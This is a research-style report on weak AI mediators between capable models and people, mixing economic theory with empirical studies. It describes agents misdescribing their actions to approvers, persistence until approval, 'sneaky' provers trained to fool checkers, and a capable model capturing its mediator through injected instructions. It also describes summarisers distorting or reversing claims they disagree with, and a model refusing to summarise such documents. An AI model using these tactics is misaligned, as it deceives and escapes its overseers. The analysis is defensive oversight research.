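*The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (Corrao and Dai, 2026) compares direct talk with two kinds of mediator. Both mediators commit in advance to a rule, which may involve lotteries. The first applies its rule to whatever the sender reports, and the second applies it to the truth, which it can verify. Economists call the second arrangement Bayesian persuasion.

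Their model differs from the budget example in two ways. The sender's payoff depends only on what the receiver does, as with the sales assistant who always wants a sale. And the mediator serves the sender, so it uses whichever rule gives the sender the highest average payoff.

In the main example, a seller lists a product on an online platform. The product suits either general users or specialists, and only the seller knows which. The three potential buyers are two general users and one specialist. The price is 1/3, and the product is worth 1 to a buyer it suits and nothing to anyone else, so a buyer purchases if the chance that it suits them is at least 1/3. The seller wants as many sales as possible.

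Suppose the product suits specialists with probability 1/4. If buyers learn nothing more, the two general users buy and the specialist doesn't. The seller wants to persuade the specialist without losing the general users, which requires buyers to believe this probability is between 1/3 and 2/3.

Direct talk can't achieve this. If one message led to three sales and another to two, the seller would always send the first. Buyers would then learn nothing from it, and the specialist would stay away. So every message the seller uses must lead to the same average number of sales, which here is two.

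The platform can do better by choosing among three public messages. "For general users" leads to two sales, "for either" leads to three, and "for specialists" leads to one. The table gives the probability of each message under the platform's best rules.

| What the platform can do | Product suits | "General users" | "Either" | "Specialists" | Average sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only hear the seller's report | General users | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2.5 |
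| Only hear the seller's report | Specialists | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.5 |
| Check the product | General users | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2.67 |
| Check the product | Specialists | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

A platform that can't check the seller's report has to make both possible reports equally attractive to the seller. It does this by sometimes announcing "for specialists", which loses the seller two general users. Without that risk, every seller would claim to have a specialist product. A platform that can check doesn't need to send that message, and average sales rise from 2.5 to 2.75.

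For any prior probability p below 1/3, the seller's average sales are 2 with direct talk, 2 + p/(1 − 2p) with a platform that can't check, and 2 + 3p with one that can. When p is small, the platform that can't check raises sales by only about a third as much as the one that can.

### The zero-covariance condition

Corrao and Dai show that the example reflects a general rule. Let μ be the probability that buyers assign to a specialist product after reading a message, and v the seller's average payoff from that message. A mediator that can't check can bring about a pattern of beliefs and payoffs only if

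Cov(μ, v) = E[(μ − p)v] = 0

The seller's payoff must be uncorrelated with how convinced buyers are that the product is for specialists. A report of "specialist" makes messages with a high μ more likely. If those messages also gave sellers a higher payoff on average, every seller would report "specialist", and if they gave a lower one, every seller would report "general". As in all three arrangements, the buyers' beliefs must also average to p, and buyers must respond to each message in their own interest.

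In direct talk, v must be the same after every message, but v can vary when a mediator can check what it is told.

Their central result is that whenever a mediator that can check what it is told gives the sender more than direct talk does, a mediator that can't check gives the sender strictly less than the one that can, even if it uses lotteries.

The proof starts with a rule that doesn't use checking and under which some messages give the sender a higher payoff than others. A mediator that can check could send the higher-payoff messages slightly more often and the lower-payoff ones slightly less often, in proportion to how far each message's payoff is from the average. Because payoffs and beliefs are uncorrelated, this change leaves the average belief at p, so the receiver can go on interpreting each message as before. The sender's average payoff rises, so the original rule was not the best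 one available to the mediator. The only exception is a rule under which every message gives the sender the same payoff, and direct talk could have achieved that without a mediator.

A mediator that can't check what it is told improves on direct talk only when, roughly, there is a belief near the prior that the sender likes and a more extreme belief in the same direction that the sender dislikes, such as "either" and "specialists" in the example. An agent that only wants approval is never in this position, because more confidence in its proposal never hurts it. This fits the earlier finding about yes-or-no decisions.

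The central result can fail if the sender's preferences depend on the state, as they do in the budget example. Corrao and Dai construct such a case, in which a mediator that can't check does as well as one that can, and better than direct talk. The result can also fail when the mediator sends different private messages to several receivers.

### Whom the mediator serves

All the payoffs so far are the seller's. An operator who puts a trusted model in front of a person presumably wants to help that person, so the buyers' payoffs matter more here. The next table gives the buyers' total surplus (the value they get minus the price they pay) when p is 1/4. These figures follow from the payoffs in the example, but Corrao and Dai don't report them.

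| Arrangement | Buyers' surplus if the rule serves the seller | Buyers' surplus if the rule serves the buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator that can't check | 0.917 | 1.053 |
| Mediator that can check | 0.833 | 1.167 |

With direct talk, the buyers' surplus lies between 0.833 and 0.958, depending on the equilibrium. Buyers who hear nothing get 0.833.

Checking helps whichever side the rule favours. If the mediator serves the buyers, it reveals what it has verified, and they get 1.167. If it serves the seller, its checking leaves buyers no better off than if they had heard nothing, and worse off than if it couldn't check. So a vendor's assurance that its mediator verifies what the capable model reports doesn't by itself show that the person benefits.

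The zero-covariance condition does carry over to a mediator that serves the receiver, because it restricts what any mediator can do without checking. A version of the strict-loss result also carries over. A mediator that can't check can give the receiver the full benefit of the sender's knowledge only when no mediator is needed. If such a mediator always led the receiver to the best action for the true state, the sender would report honestly only if its average payoff were the same in every state. But then the sender would have no reason to lie and could tell the receiver the truth directly.

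### How much does partial checking help?

Checking a few reports can help the engineer about as much as adding the best possible noise. Suppose the mediator in the budget example can find the right share for one report in eight, chosen at random. It tells the engineer the true figure in those cases and passes the other reports on unchanged. The capable model's message matters only when the mediator doesn't check, so the model writes what it would have written to the engineer directly. At a bias of 0.2, the engineer's loss is 7/8 of the 0.0608 loss from direct talk, or 0.0532, about the same as under the best noisy rule. With checking, the mediator never recommends 0.2 when the right share is far higher, as it sometimes does under the noisy rule.

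Imprecise facts also help. If the city's inspection records show only whether θ is above or below 0.5, the engineer can spend 0.75 or 0.25 respectively and limit the loss to 0.021 without consulting the capable model. Adding the best noisy rule within each half would reduce the loss only to 0.020. Even if the mediator misread the records up to about 15% of the time, the engineer would still do better than with the best mediator that can't check.

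That last figure assumes that the mistakes are random and that the engineer knows how common they are. A weaker model checking a stronger one probably makes more mistakes when the stronger one's errors are subtle.

### Showing the approver the actual action

A mediator can easily check what will happen if someone clicks "approve", even without understanding the capable model's reasoning. Many agents write their own approval requests, so the approver reads a description that may differ from the actual action. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a system in which the agent doesn't write the request. A program on a separate computer, which the agent can't reach, stores the exact command the agent wants to run and generates an approval card from it, listing details such as every recipient and amount. After approval, the program runs only the stored command.

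They tested the card on 15 language models from nine vendors. The models acted as automated approvers, a role that models already play in some deployed agents. Each model judged 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones designed to look slightly suspicious. It saw each request in three forms: the agent's description alone, the card with the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted, and the card without that explanation.

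| | Agent's description | Card with the agent's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 30% | 98% |
| Range across the 15 models | 13% to 52% | 90% to 100% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 16% |

The models were the same in both conditions, so the improvement came from what they read. In one item, the agent's description left out one recipient of an email. All 15 models approved when they read the description and refused when they read the card. A more capable approver could not have caught the omission by reading the description, because nothing in it was suspicious.

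Most of the mistaken refusals came from a flaw in the test items. The researchers had filled message bodies with dummy text such as "report placeholder", which appeared on the card but not in the agent's description. Of the 103 refusals of harmless cards, 88 cited the placeholder, and models objected that the agent was sending dummy text instead of the report. Without those 88, the rate of mistaken refusals would have been about 2%. The flaw can't explain the card's success, because the catch rate would still be 92% if every refusal of a harmful card that mentioned a placeholder were counted as a miss.

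Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how rare harmful requests are. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the card is better when approving a harmful request is more than about 235 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. With a 2% rate of mistaken refusals, this break-even ratio falls to about 29. Both ratios are probably too high, because the harmless test items were harder to judge than ordinary requests.

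No human subjects took part. Kodathala and colleagues also simulated human approvers, but they had to assume how often people overlook things. When a simulated approver believed whatever the agent wrote, false descriptions got harmful actions approved 54% of the time, with or without a card that included the agent's explanation. Removing the explanation from the card cut this to 5%. For the language models, removing it made almost no difference. Nobody knows yet whether real people would respond more like this simulated approver or like the language models, so leaving the explanation off the card seems safer.

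Persistence also remained a problem. When a compromised agent sent many requests, a simulated human eventually approved one 45% to 60% of the time, even with limits on how often the agent could ask. Each request gives the approver another chance to make a mistake.

The card verifies what the agent is about to do, but not whether it is a good idea. With the card, the models did worst, at 88%, on items where the agent had changed a value to something plausible. In the budget example, a card could guarantee that an approval for $400,000 doesn't release $600,000, but the engineer couldn't learn from it that the pipeline needs only $200,000.

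### Mistakes and omissions

To judge whether advice is sound, the mediator has to follow the capable model's argument and notice what it leaves out. Even if the mediator can catch every false statement, the capable model can still withhold relevant information.

In theory, withholding fails if the engineer knows that the capable model has proof of θ and can choose whether to show it. The engineer responds to silence by spending the average of θ over the cases in which the model would be silent. When θ is above that average, showing the proof brings the model more money than silence, so it shows the proof. This removes the highest cases from the silent group and lowers its average, which gives the model a reason to show the proof in the next-highest cases too. This repeats until silence can only mean that θ is zero. Economists call this process unravelling, and it leaves the engineer with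 no loss.

The model can exploit an engineer who draws no conclusions from silence and spends 0.5 whenever there is no proof. At a bias of 0.2, the model would stay silent whenever θ is between 0.1 and 0.5, and the engineer's loss would be 0.021. This is well below the 0.0533 loss with the best mediator that can't check, but the engineer could avoid all of it by considering why the model offered no proof.

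Small language models often fail in this way. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) gave four models with roughly 2 to 26 billion parameters worked solutions to mathematical word problems and asked whether the answer followed. He had deleted a necessary step from some of the solutions. The models accepted 78% to 99% of these incomplete solutions. The largest model accepted 95%, so size alone didn't solve the problem.

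Madiraju points out that a judge can often infer the missing step from the rest of the solution and can then reasonably say that the answer follows. The models were not asked whether every step was present. One of them also called nearly everything valid. The largest model's results are more informative. It flagged 29% of solutions containing an invented fact, but only 5% of those with a deleted step, barely more than the 2% of intact solutions it flagged.

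Another of his experiments suggests a reason. He added to the question a fact that the original problem didn't support. When the fact was useless, such as where a person was born, models often replied that the problem didn't give enough information. When it was a price they could use in a calculation, they gave that reply much less often and tended to use the price. Accepting a price that the questioner supplies is normal in conversation, but it is a problem in a mediator that receives its facts from a capable model with its own aims. Instructing one small model to label each question as answerable or not before responding made matters worse, lowering its accuracy on answerable questions from 61% to 39%.

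Stronger senders also make errors that are harder to find. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The checkers caught a smaller share of wrong answers when a more capable model had written them. Good checkers were generally good at solving the problems, but on the hardest problems a stronger checker sometimes added little. The mathematics benchmark *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested models that were near the frontier at the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a relatively weak checker, marked most steps as correct and could not identify the errors of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

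None of these models was trying to deceive its checker. A sender that tailored its errors or omissions to a particular checker would presumably get more of them past it.

### Training the capable model to be checkable

Developers can also train the capable model to write answers that a weaker one can check. This seems to require deliberate effort. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they could finish the problem correctly. Across 12 openly available models, the more accurate ones tended to write reasoning that helped the small models less, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model ranked second to last for helping them. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the more accurate models, ranked first, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

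Roytburg and colleagues left out Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini because the developers of these models release only summaries of their reasoning. A mediator that withholds the original text, as one that adds noise must, also prevents outsiders from checking that text.

The best-known training method comes from OpenAI. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large model to solve school mathematics problems and a much smaller one to judge whether the solutions were right. They aimed for two properties:

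- Completeness: the large model's solutions are correct, and the small model accepts them.
- Soundness: the small model rejects every incorrect solution, including those that a similar large model has written to fool it.

Training alternates between the large model and the checker. The large model earns reward for solutions that convince the checker, correct ones in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The checker then trains on both kinds, so a trick that worked in one round is less likely to work in the next.

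OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that human judges working under time pressure also became better at assessing the helpful solutions as training went on. By contrast, people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a model trained only to be correct as on less optimised ones. But the same judges became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions. The method therefore also produces a model that is better at misleading people, which a developer would have to keep out of use.

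Checkability came at a cost in accuracy, which Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The large model achieved only about half of the improvement that it got from training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, found a far higher cost in a replication with small models:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6% |
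| Correctness only | 57.0% |
| Correctness and checkability in one model | 22.3% |
| Correctness only, followed by a separate translator | 56.9% |

Their remedy, in the last row, adds a second model between the solver and the checker. One model solves the problem, and the second, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a weaker checker can assess it. The translator has to keep the original answer, and did so 99.8% of the time. Training rewarded it for being convincing when that answer was right and penalised it for being convincing when the answer was wrong. An ideal translator would therefore make a wrong answer look wrong, which an ordinary summariser is not designed to do.

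Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They note another possible cause of the combined model's low accuracy, which is that it had no room to reason before writing its solution. The translator was as large as the solver, so the experiment doesn't show that a weaker model could do the translating.

A simpler change to training may avoid the loss of accuracy. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured whether a separate model reached the same answer from the reasoning alone as it did when it could also see the question. They trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers, and its reasoning became less self-sufficient by this measure on 17 of them. Adding a reward for self-sufficient reasoning reversed the decline and kept accuracy about the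 same. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is lenient, since reasoning can pass without containing every necessary step. The judges in Madiraju's experiment easily overlooked deleted steps, so a model trained this way could still leave out an important step unnoticed.

All three training methods reward correct answers, so they need problems whose answers somebody already knows. School mathematics problems come with answer keys, but nobody has one for the right share of next year's repair budget. The city could train and test on past repairs, where engineers have since dug up the pipe and seen its condition. It would then have to hope that the habit of showing checkable work carried over to new decisions.

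## How much is lost when a weaker model summarises a stronger one?

A weaker model that summarises a stronger one can lose much of what the person needs, and the summary's brevity often accounts for the least of that loss. In experiments, a model that could do a task well failed to explain it to a weaker reader, and models rewriting single sentences changed how certain the sentences sounded up to three quarters of the time. More capable summarisers make fewer comprehension errors, but they don't reliably preserve doubts, and they may be more likely to alter claims they would rate as false.

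### Three kinds of loss

A summary can lose information in three ways:

- Compression: the summary is shorter than the original, so it can't hold everything.
- Comprehension: the summariser misunderstands the original, or can't put into words what it has understood.
- Selection: the summariser understands the original but keeps the wrong parts of it, or alters them.

A perfect summariser would cause only the compression loss, which is tiny in the budget example. Suppose the capable model is honest and the engineer knows this, so that the model's bias adds no loss. If the summary gives only the tenth of the range that contains θ, the engineer spends the midpoint of that tenth and has a loss of 0.0008.

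Misunderstanding does more damage. If the summariser misreads one report in ten and passes on an unrelated figure, the loss is 0.016, even for an engineer who knows the error rate and allows for it.

Poor selection of what to include can be as bad. Suppose the capable model is only guessing in one report in five, and its report always states this. An engineer who reads that warning ignores the guess and spends 0.5, so the average loss is 0.017. If the summariser drops the warning, the engineer can't tell guesses from real estimates, and the average loss rises to at least 0.030. Keeping the warning can therefore reduce the loss far more than keeping a second decimal place.

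### The invented-language study

*Oversight of automated research via summarisation* measures how much a summary helps a weaker reader. The researchers built 48 artificial languages using grammar rules from real languages. Each had a basic grammar and some rarer exceptions, such as a prefix that appears only on grammatical objects that refer to animals.

For each language, a strong model (Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 or Haiku 4.5) studied 100 phrases with their English translations. It then summarised the grammar within a limited number of tokens, the short chunks of text that models process. A weaker model, Gemma-3-12B, used the summary to translate 40 new phrases. Every model also had a glossary, so the summary only had to cover the grammar.

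To measure how useful each summary was, the researchers gave Gemma worked examples in place of the summary and looked at how many it needed to match its score with the summary. With Opus's 150-token summary, Gemma translated 43% of the phrases correctly, about the same as the 40% it got with all 100 examples. It needed about 15 examples to match its score with Sonnet's best summary, and fewer than 10 to match its score with Haiku's.

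Sonnet's translations were 93% accurate, compared with 99% for Opus, so the two models differed much more as summarisers than as translators. In one published summary, Sonnet put the verb in the wrong place and described the animal prefix as a sign of the singular. These errors suggest that a model may be able to translate many phrases by comparing them with similar examples, without working out the rules. If so, an operator who chose a mediator by its scores on the sender's tasks would be testing the wrong ability.

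The study is only indirect evidence about weak mediators, because its summarisers were stronger than their reader and worked from raw examples instead of another model's report. The closest case was a control in which Gemma wrote the summary itself. Gemma translated no better with that summary than with the glossary alone. The 100 examples had helped it considerably, so it could evidently use patterns that it couldn't describe.

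Compression and selection also affected the results. When summaries were capped below 150 tokens, every summariser started leaving rules out, and Opus was better than the others at choosing which to keep. Above that length, Opus's summaries contained much the same rules in more words, and Gemma translated less accurately.

Opus's summary even helped Gemma more than the complete rulebook the researchers used to generate the languages. The advantage came from the wording, since a rulebook cut down to the rules in Opus's summary also helped less than the summary did. The data-processing inequality allows this because it limits the information in a text, but not how much of it a weak reader can use.

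A reader can be too weak to act on a summary but still able to use it to check work. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, translated no better with any of the summaries. But with Opus's summary it told right translations from wrong ones 64% of the time, up from 51% with only the glossary. Gemma judged translations better with Opus's best summary than with all 100 examples.

The researchers also tested how the summarisers handled conflicting evidence by changing the word order in some of the examples. Opus often declined to state a word order, while Sonnet kept stating one even when half of the examples were wrong. An engineer reading a summary like Sonnet's would not know how divided the evidence was.

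Gemma did best when given both the summary and the examples, translating 50% of the phrases correctly. Unless something else requires the mediator to withhold the original, an operator should probably provide it alongside the summary.

### Summaries of a model's reasoning

The reasoning summaries that AI companies show customers are closer to a weaker model summarising a stronger one. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) compared such summaries with the underlying reasoning, which was about five times as long. They read 18 pairs from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol, all on competition mathematics problems.

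In one pair, the model recalled a value tentatively in its reasoning, but the summary presented it as definite. In another, the summary covered only some closing remarks about formatting the answer and contained no mathematics. Compression doesn't explain either fault, because a summary a fifth as long as the original has room to mark a value as uncertain and to include some mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues consider such faults consistent with a less capable model summarising a more capable one. With only 33 pairs, the comparison can't establish how common these faults are.

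Sometimes the summary is empty, in which case the reader can at least tell that something is missing. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights under three sets of instructions. The reasoning summaries came back empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases, although the models had used thousands of tokens to reason.

Very short summaries may be more misleading than longer ones. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) looked for signs that the model had considered whether its references could be verified. When the model reasoned at high effort, these signs appeared in about 17% of summaries of 51 to 100 tokens and in 80% of the longest ones. A reader of a short summary might conclude that the model hadn't considered verifiability, when in fact the summariser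 had left it out. But the model may also have considered it less in those cases, since longer summaries could reflect longer reasoning.

### Lost qualifications

Models often turn tentative statements into definite ones, even when they don't need to shorten the text. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. In one case, a radiologist had listed a lung disease among several possible explanations for a finding, and the model's paraphrase attributed the finding to that disease.

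Between 12.5% and 75% of the rewritten sentences, depending on the model and the task, expressed more or less certainty than the original. Most of the models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Differences in length did not fully explain the changes. Another language model compared the sentences, and it agreed with the average human view better than a typical individual did. But people often disagreed about which sentence sounded more certain, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

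Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested 4,900 summaries by ten models for a related fault, overgeneralisation. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if, for example, it turned a result about the patients in one trial into a claim about patients in general. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did this in 26% to 73% of cases, while summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. For a set of medical articles, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by medical experts.

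Those models are now old, but people may still summarise more faithfully. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), summaries written by people were judged more faithful to the source than those of five models in about 68% of comparisons. This fell to 64% after the models revised their own summaries. A plausible reason is that the models dropped material they had low confidence in, which makes errors less likely but can remove the doubt an engineer most needs to hear about.

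Instructions to the summariser don't reliably prevent distortion. Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of overgeneralising. Belem and colleagues tested a set of instructions that included an explicit request to preserve the original's certainty, and it cut the share of distorted sentences from 64% to 42% when models rewrote findings as news. Increases and decreases in certainty also became about equally common, which removes the overall slant, but an engineer reading a single summary still can't tell whether it overstates or understates the evidence.

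The two studies also conflict on whether to make the summariser's word choice less random. At the least random setting, Peters and Chin-Yee found much less overgeneralisation, but Belem and colleagues found more distortion of certainty. An operator therefore has to test the setting on the particular model and task.

Evaluators often score summaries by how closely they resemble ones written by people. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) found that methods which scored higher on resemblance tended to score lower on factual faithfulness, with a correlation of −0.69. An operator who chose a summariser by resemblance alone could therefore end up with a less faithful one.

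### Repeated retelling

A long task may be summarised in several rounds. For example, one model might condense each day's work on the pipeline, and another might condense the daily summaries into a monthly report. By the data-processing inequality, later rounds can't restore information that earlier ones lost.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a 195-word news article about library renovations through 100 retellings by Gemini 3 Flash. The only instruction was to share the important parts with the next AI agent. On average, about nine of the 26 tracked details survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 retellings. The name of the city always survived. Hedges were among the earliest losses, and half of them disappeared after a single retelling. When the researchers asked for a final version for a human reader, the model restored almost nothing that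 had been lost.

A second experiment used ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to extremely assertive. After 100 retellings, all ten expressed roughly the same moderate confidence, and the gap between the most and least assertive versions had shrunk from 4.8 points to 0.6 on a ten-point scale. Retelling therefore doesn't always make claims sound more certain. Here it toned down the boldest versions, but it also left readers almost no way to tell speculation from claims of proof.

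Belem and colleagues found that drift was more one-sided when models paraphrased radiology reports. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) studied repeated translation and found that longer chains distorted the text more, and that using more languages or models often did too.

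A single mediator adds only one retelling, so the losses after 100 retellings don't show how much it would lose. The early losses are more relevant, and they fall heavily on hedges. Readers may not notice what is missing. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments, people rated the retold texts as more credible and polished than the originals but recalled fewer facts from them.

### Which losses shrink with a better mediator?

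Comprehension losses shrink most clearly as the summarising model improves. In the invented-language study, stronger models worked out more of the grammar from the same examples, and their advantage was greatest for the rare exceptions. But if the model being summarised improves as well, its reasoning may become harder to follow. Roytburg and colleagues found a trade-off between a model's accuracy and how much its reasoning helps small models. The trade-off barely weakened when they controlled for the length of the reasoning, so length explains little of it. Comprehension therefore probably depends on the capability gap between the two models and on how clearly the stronger one writes.

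Selection doesn't improve so reliably. Belem and colleagues compared smaller and larger models from the same companies:

| Model | Certainty changed when rewriting findings as news | Certainty changed when paraphrasing radiology reports |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 44% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 40% | 11% |
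| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 19% |

The larger Claude models did better than the smaller ones on news but hardly any better on radiology reports, and the largest GPT model did worse than the middle one on both. The weakest model from one company also beat the strongest from another on both tasks. An operator therefore can't assume that the most capable model will be the most careful summariser.

The loss from compression grows with the amount of information the sender has, regardless of the mediator's skill. If a summary divides the range of possible repair costs into ten equal bands, widening that range from $1 million to $4 million makes the engineer's loss 16 times as large. Adding a digit remedies this for a single number, but there is no such easy remedy for a large body of research, because a summary also has to convey how the findings depend on one another.

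Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that it is easy to misjudge how much the errors in different reports depend on each other, especially when AI agents with similar training produce the research. Suppose twelve reports each estimate the right share of the budget with a typical error of 0.1. If the errors are independent, averaging the reports reduces the typical error to about 0.03. If half of the error variance is common to all twelve, the typical error of the average is still about 0.07. A reader given only the average and the number of reports could not tell which case applied. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that training AI systems for human approval leaves mostly the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A weaker mediator trained on similar judgements may well miss the same errors.

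### When the summariser disagrees

One form of distortion seems to grow as models become more capable. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses 940 pairs of documents written to differ only in their main claim. The tested model was likely to agree with one claim and disagree with the other. A faithful summary would report either claim as written, perhaps with a clearly separate disclaimer.

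Every model was less faithful to claims it disagreed with. The gap ranged from 4 to 32 percentage points and was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was 7 points for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 26 points for the 70-billion-parameter version. Most of the gap seems to come from training on human or AI preferences between answers. The developers of Tulu 3 published its intermediate versions, and in the 70-billion-parameter model the gap rose from 4 to 31 points during preference training.

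A refusal to summarise is easier to notice than a summary that reverses the source's claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarise 47% of safety-related documents containing claims it disagreed with, and almost never reversed the claim. After preference training, the Tulu model reversed the claim in 47% of such documents without saying so. Asking models to reason first often made matters worse, and widened the gap from 26 to 41 points for the larger Llama model.

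A model's disagreement with a claim probably isn't the main reason its summary loses hedges. Belem and colleagues found no meaningful link between models' beliefs about scientific claims and how they changed the certainty of those claims. Zahraei and colleagues found that where models had no firm opinion, such as on contested political questions, they summarised almost everything faithfully when simply asked for a summary.

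Many of the disputed claims in the experiment were false or offensive, and an engineer might welcome a correction to a false claim if the mediator announced it. It is more worrying when the mediator wrongly judges a true claim to be false. A capable model is most useful when it discovers something surprising, such as an imminent failure in a pipeline with a clean inspection record, but a mediator that is confident in the record might soften or reverse the warning. A smaller mediator with fewer firm beliefs might pass the warning on more faithfully but understand less of the evidence behind it. The experiment didn't specifically test surprising truths, but an operator could do so by giving the mediator reports of well-established results that contradict what it learned in training, and counting how many its summaries report accurately.

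## What does theory say happens when the mediator is manipulated?

If the capable model takes control of the mediator and the person keeps following the mediator's recommendations, the outcome is the same as if the person had fully delegated the decision to the model. In the water department example, a controlled mediator leaves the engineer worse off than an honest one when the bias is above 0.25, and worse off than no advice at all when it is above about 0.289. An engineer who knows how likely manipulation is, or who limits what the mediator can recommend, can avoid most of this damage. The water department losses given below are calculated from the theoretical model, not measured in real systems.

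### Delegation that nobody chose

The earlier results about noise depend on the mediator committing to its rule. Capture is a failure of commitment in which the sender gains influence over what the mediator passes on. A capable model might capture the mediator by writing text that the mediator treats as an instruction. The next section covers how often such text works.

A model with full control would have the mediator recommend θ + b, its own favourite amount. An engineer who follows that recommendation has a loss of b², compared with b(1 − b)/3 under the best honest mediator. If capture happens with probability q and the engineer doesn't suspect it, the average loss is

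(1 − q) · b(1 − b)/3 + q · b²

An engineer who hears nothing has a loss of 1/12. Setting the two equal gives the probability of capture above which the engineer would do better with no advice:

q = (1 − 2b)² / [4b(4b − 1)]

| Bias | Loss with an honest mediator | Loss with a captured mediator | Probability of capture above which no advice is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.0533 | 0.0400 | none |
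| 0.27 | 0.0657 | 0.0729 | none |
| 0.30 | 0.0700 | 0.0900 | 67% |
| 0.35 | 0.0758 | 0.1225 | 16% |
| 0.40 | 0.0800 | 0.1600 | 4% |

The threshold falls quickly as the bias grows because an honest mediator helps less and a captured one does more harm. At a bias of 0.4, an honest mediator improves on silence by only 0.0033, while a captured one is worse than silence by 0.0767, 23 times as much. The mediator therefore has to be honest in at least 23 out of 24 decisions to be better than silence.

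### Why capture can lower the loss

When the model's bias is below 0.25, capture of the mediator reduces the engineer's loss, and so does full delegation, because the bias harms the engineer less than the vagueness of an honest mediator's advice does.

This should not reassure an operator much, partly because models with large biases are the most likely to attempt capture. Under the best honest mediator, the model's own loss is b(1 − b)/3 + b², and capture reduces it to zero. A model with a bias of 0.05 would gain 0.018 from capture, and one with a bias of 0.4 would gain 0.24, about thirteen times as much. If capture takes effort or risks discovery, it will tend to happen where it does the most harm.

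Like the calculation for delegation, this one leaves out disasters. At a bias of 0.2, capture lowers the loss by 0.0133, and about a 1-in-750 chance of a disaster with a loss of 10 would cancel that benefit.

The benefit might not last, either. An engineer who later learned the right share for several past decisions would notice the constant overspending and correct for it, and the model's recommendations would become cheap talk again.

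### Limiting what the mediator can recommend

The loss is b² if the engineer will accept any figure. But the optimal rule that Goltsman and colleagues describe uses only a few recommendations. At a bias of 0.2, an honest mediator recommends either 0.2 or 0.6, so an engineer who received a recommendation of 0.47 would know that something had gone wrong.

If the city's software accepts only those two figures, a model that controls the mediator can do no better than recommend the one closer to its target, which is 0.2 when θ is below 0.2 and 0.6 when θ is above 0.2. The honest rule does the same, except that it changes one high recommendation in sixteen to a low one. The model can use its control only to remove this noise. That helps an engineer who keeps following the recommendations, because 0.6 is the average of the higher states and so is a better choice for those states than 0.2.

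The best spending cap for delegation, 1 − b, also restricts a captured mediator. When the bias b is 0.2, the cap is 0.8, which still allows both honest recommendations.

| Bias | Honest mediator | Captured, any figure accepted | Captured, two figures accepted | Captured, spending capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.0533 | 0.0400 | 0.0453 | 0.0293 |
| 0.30 | 0.0700 | 0.0900 | 0.0617 | 0.0540 |
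| 0.40 | 0.0800 | 0.1600 | 0.0767 | 0.0747 |

At these biases, either restriction leaves the engineer at least as well off with a captured mediator as with an honest one. This result requires the operator to know the bias in order to set the list or the cap.

A short list also limits the damage if the operator has entirely misjudged the model's aims. A model that maximizes the engineer's loss could cause an average loss of 0.583 if the engineer would accept any share from 0 to 1, and 0.237 if the engineer would accept only 0.2 or 0.6. The second figure is still nearly three times the loss from having no advice.

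A summariser that writes free text has no such list, so its output can contain almost anything. An operator worried about capture could instead have the trusted model choose among a few fixed labels, and have ordinary code turn the label into the text the engineer reads. The engineer would then lose the explanation, so this may not be worthwhile when the explanation is the useful part.

### When the person knows about the risk

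An engineer who knows the probability of capture, and how the model would use its control, can't do worse on average than with no advice, because they can always ignore the mediator and spend 0.5. At a bias of 0.4 and a 10% chance of capture, an engineer who trusts the mediator completely has a loss of 0.088, compared with 0.083 for one who ignores it. Unfounded suspicion also increases the loss. At a bias of 0.2, an engineer who ignores an honest mediator has a loss 0.03 higher than one who trusts it.

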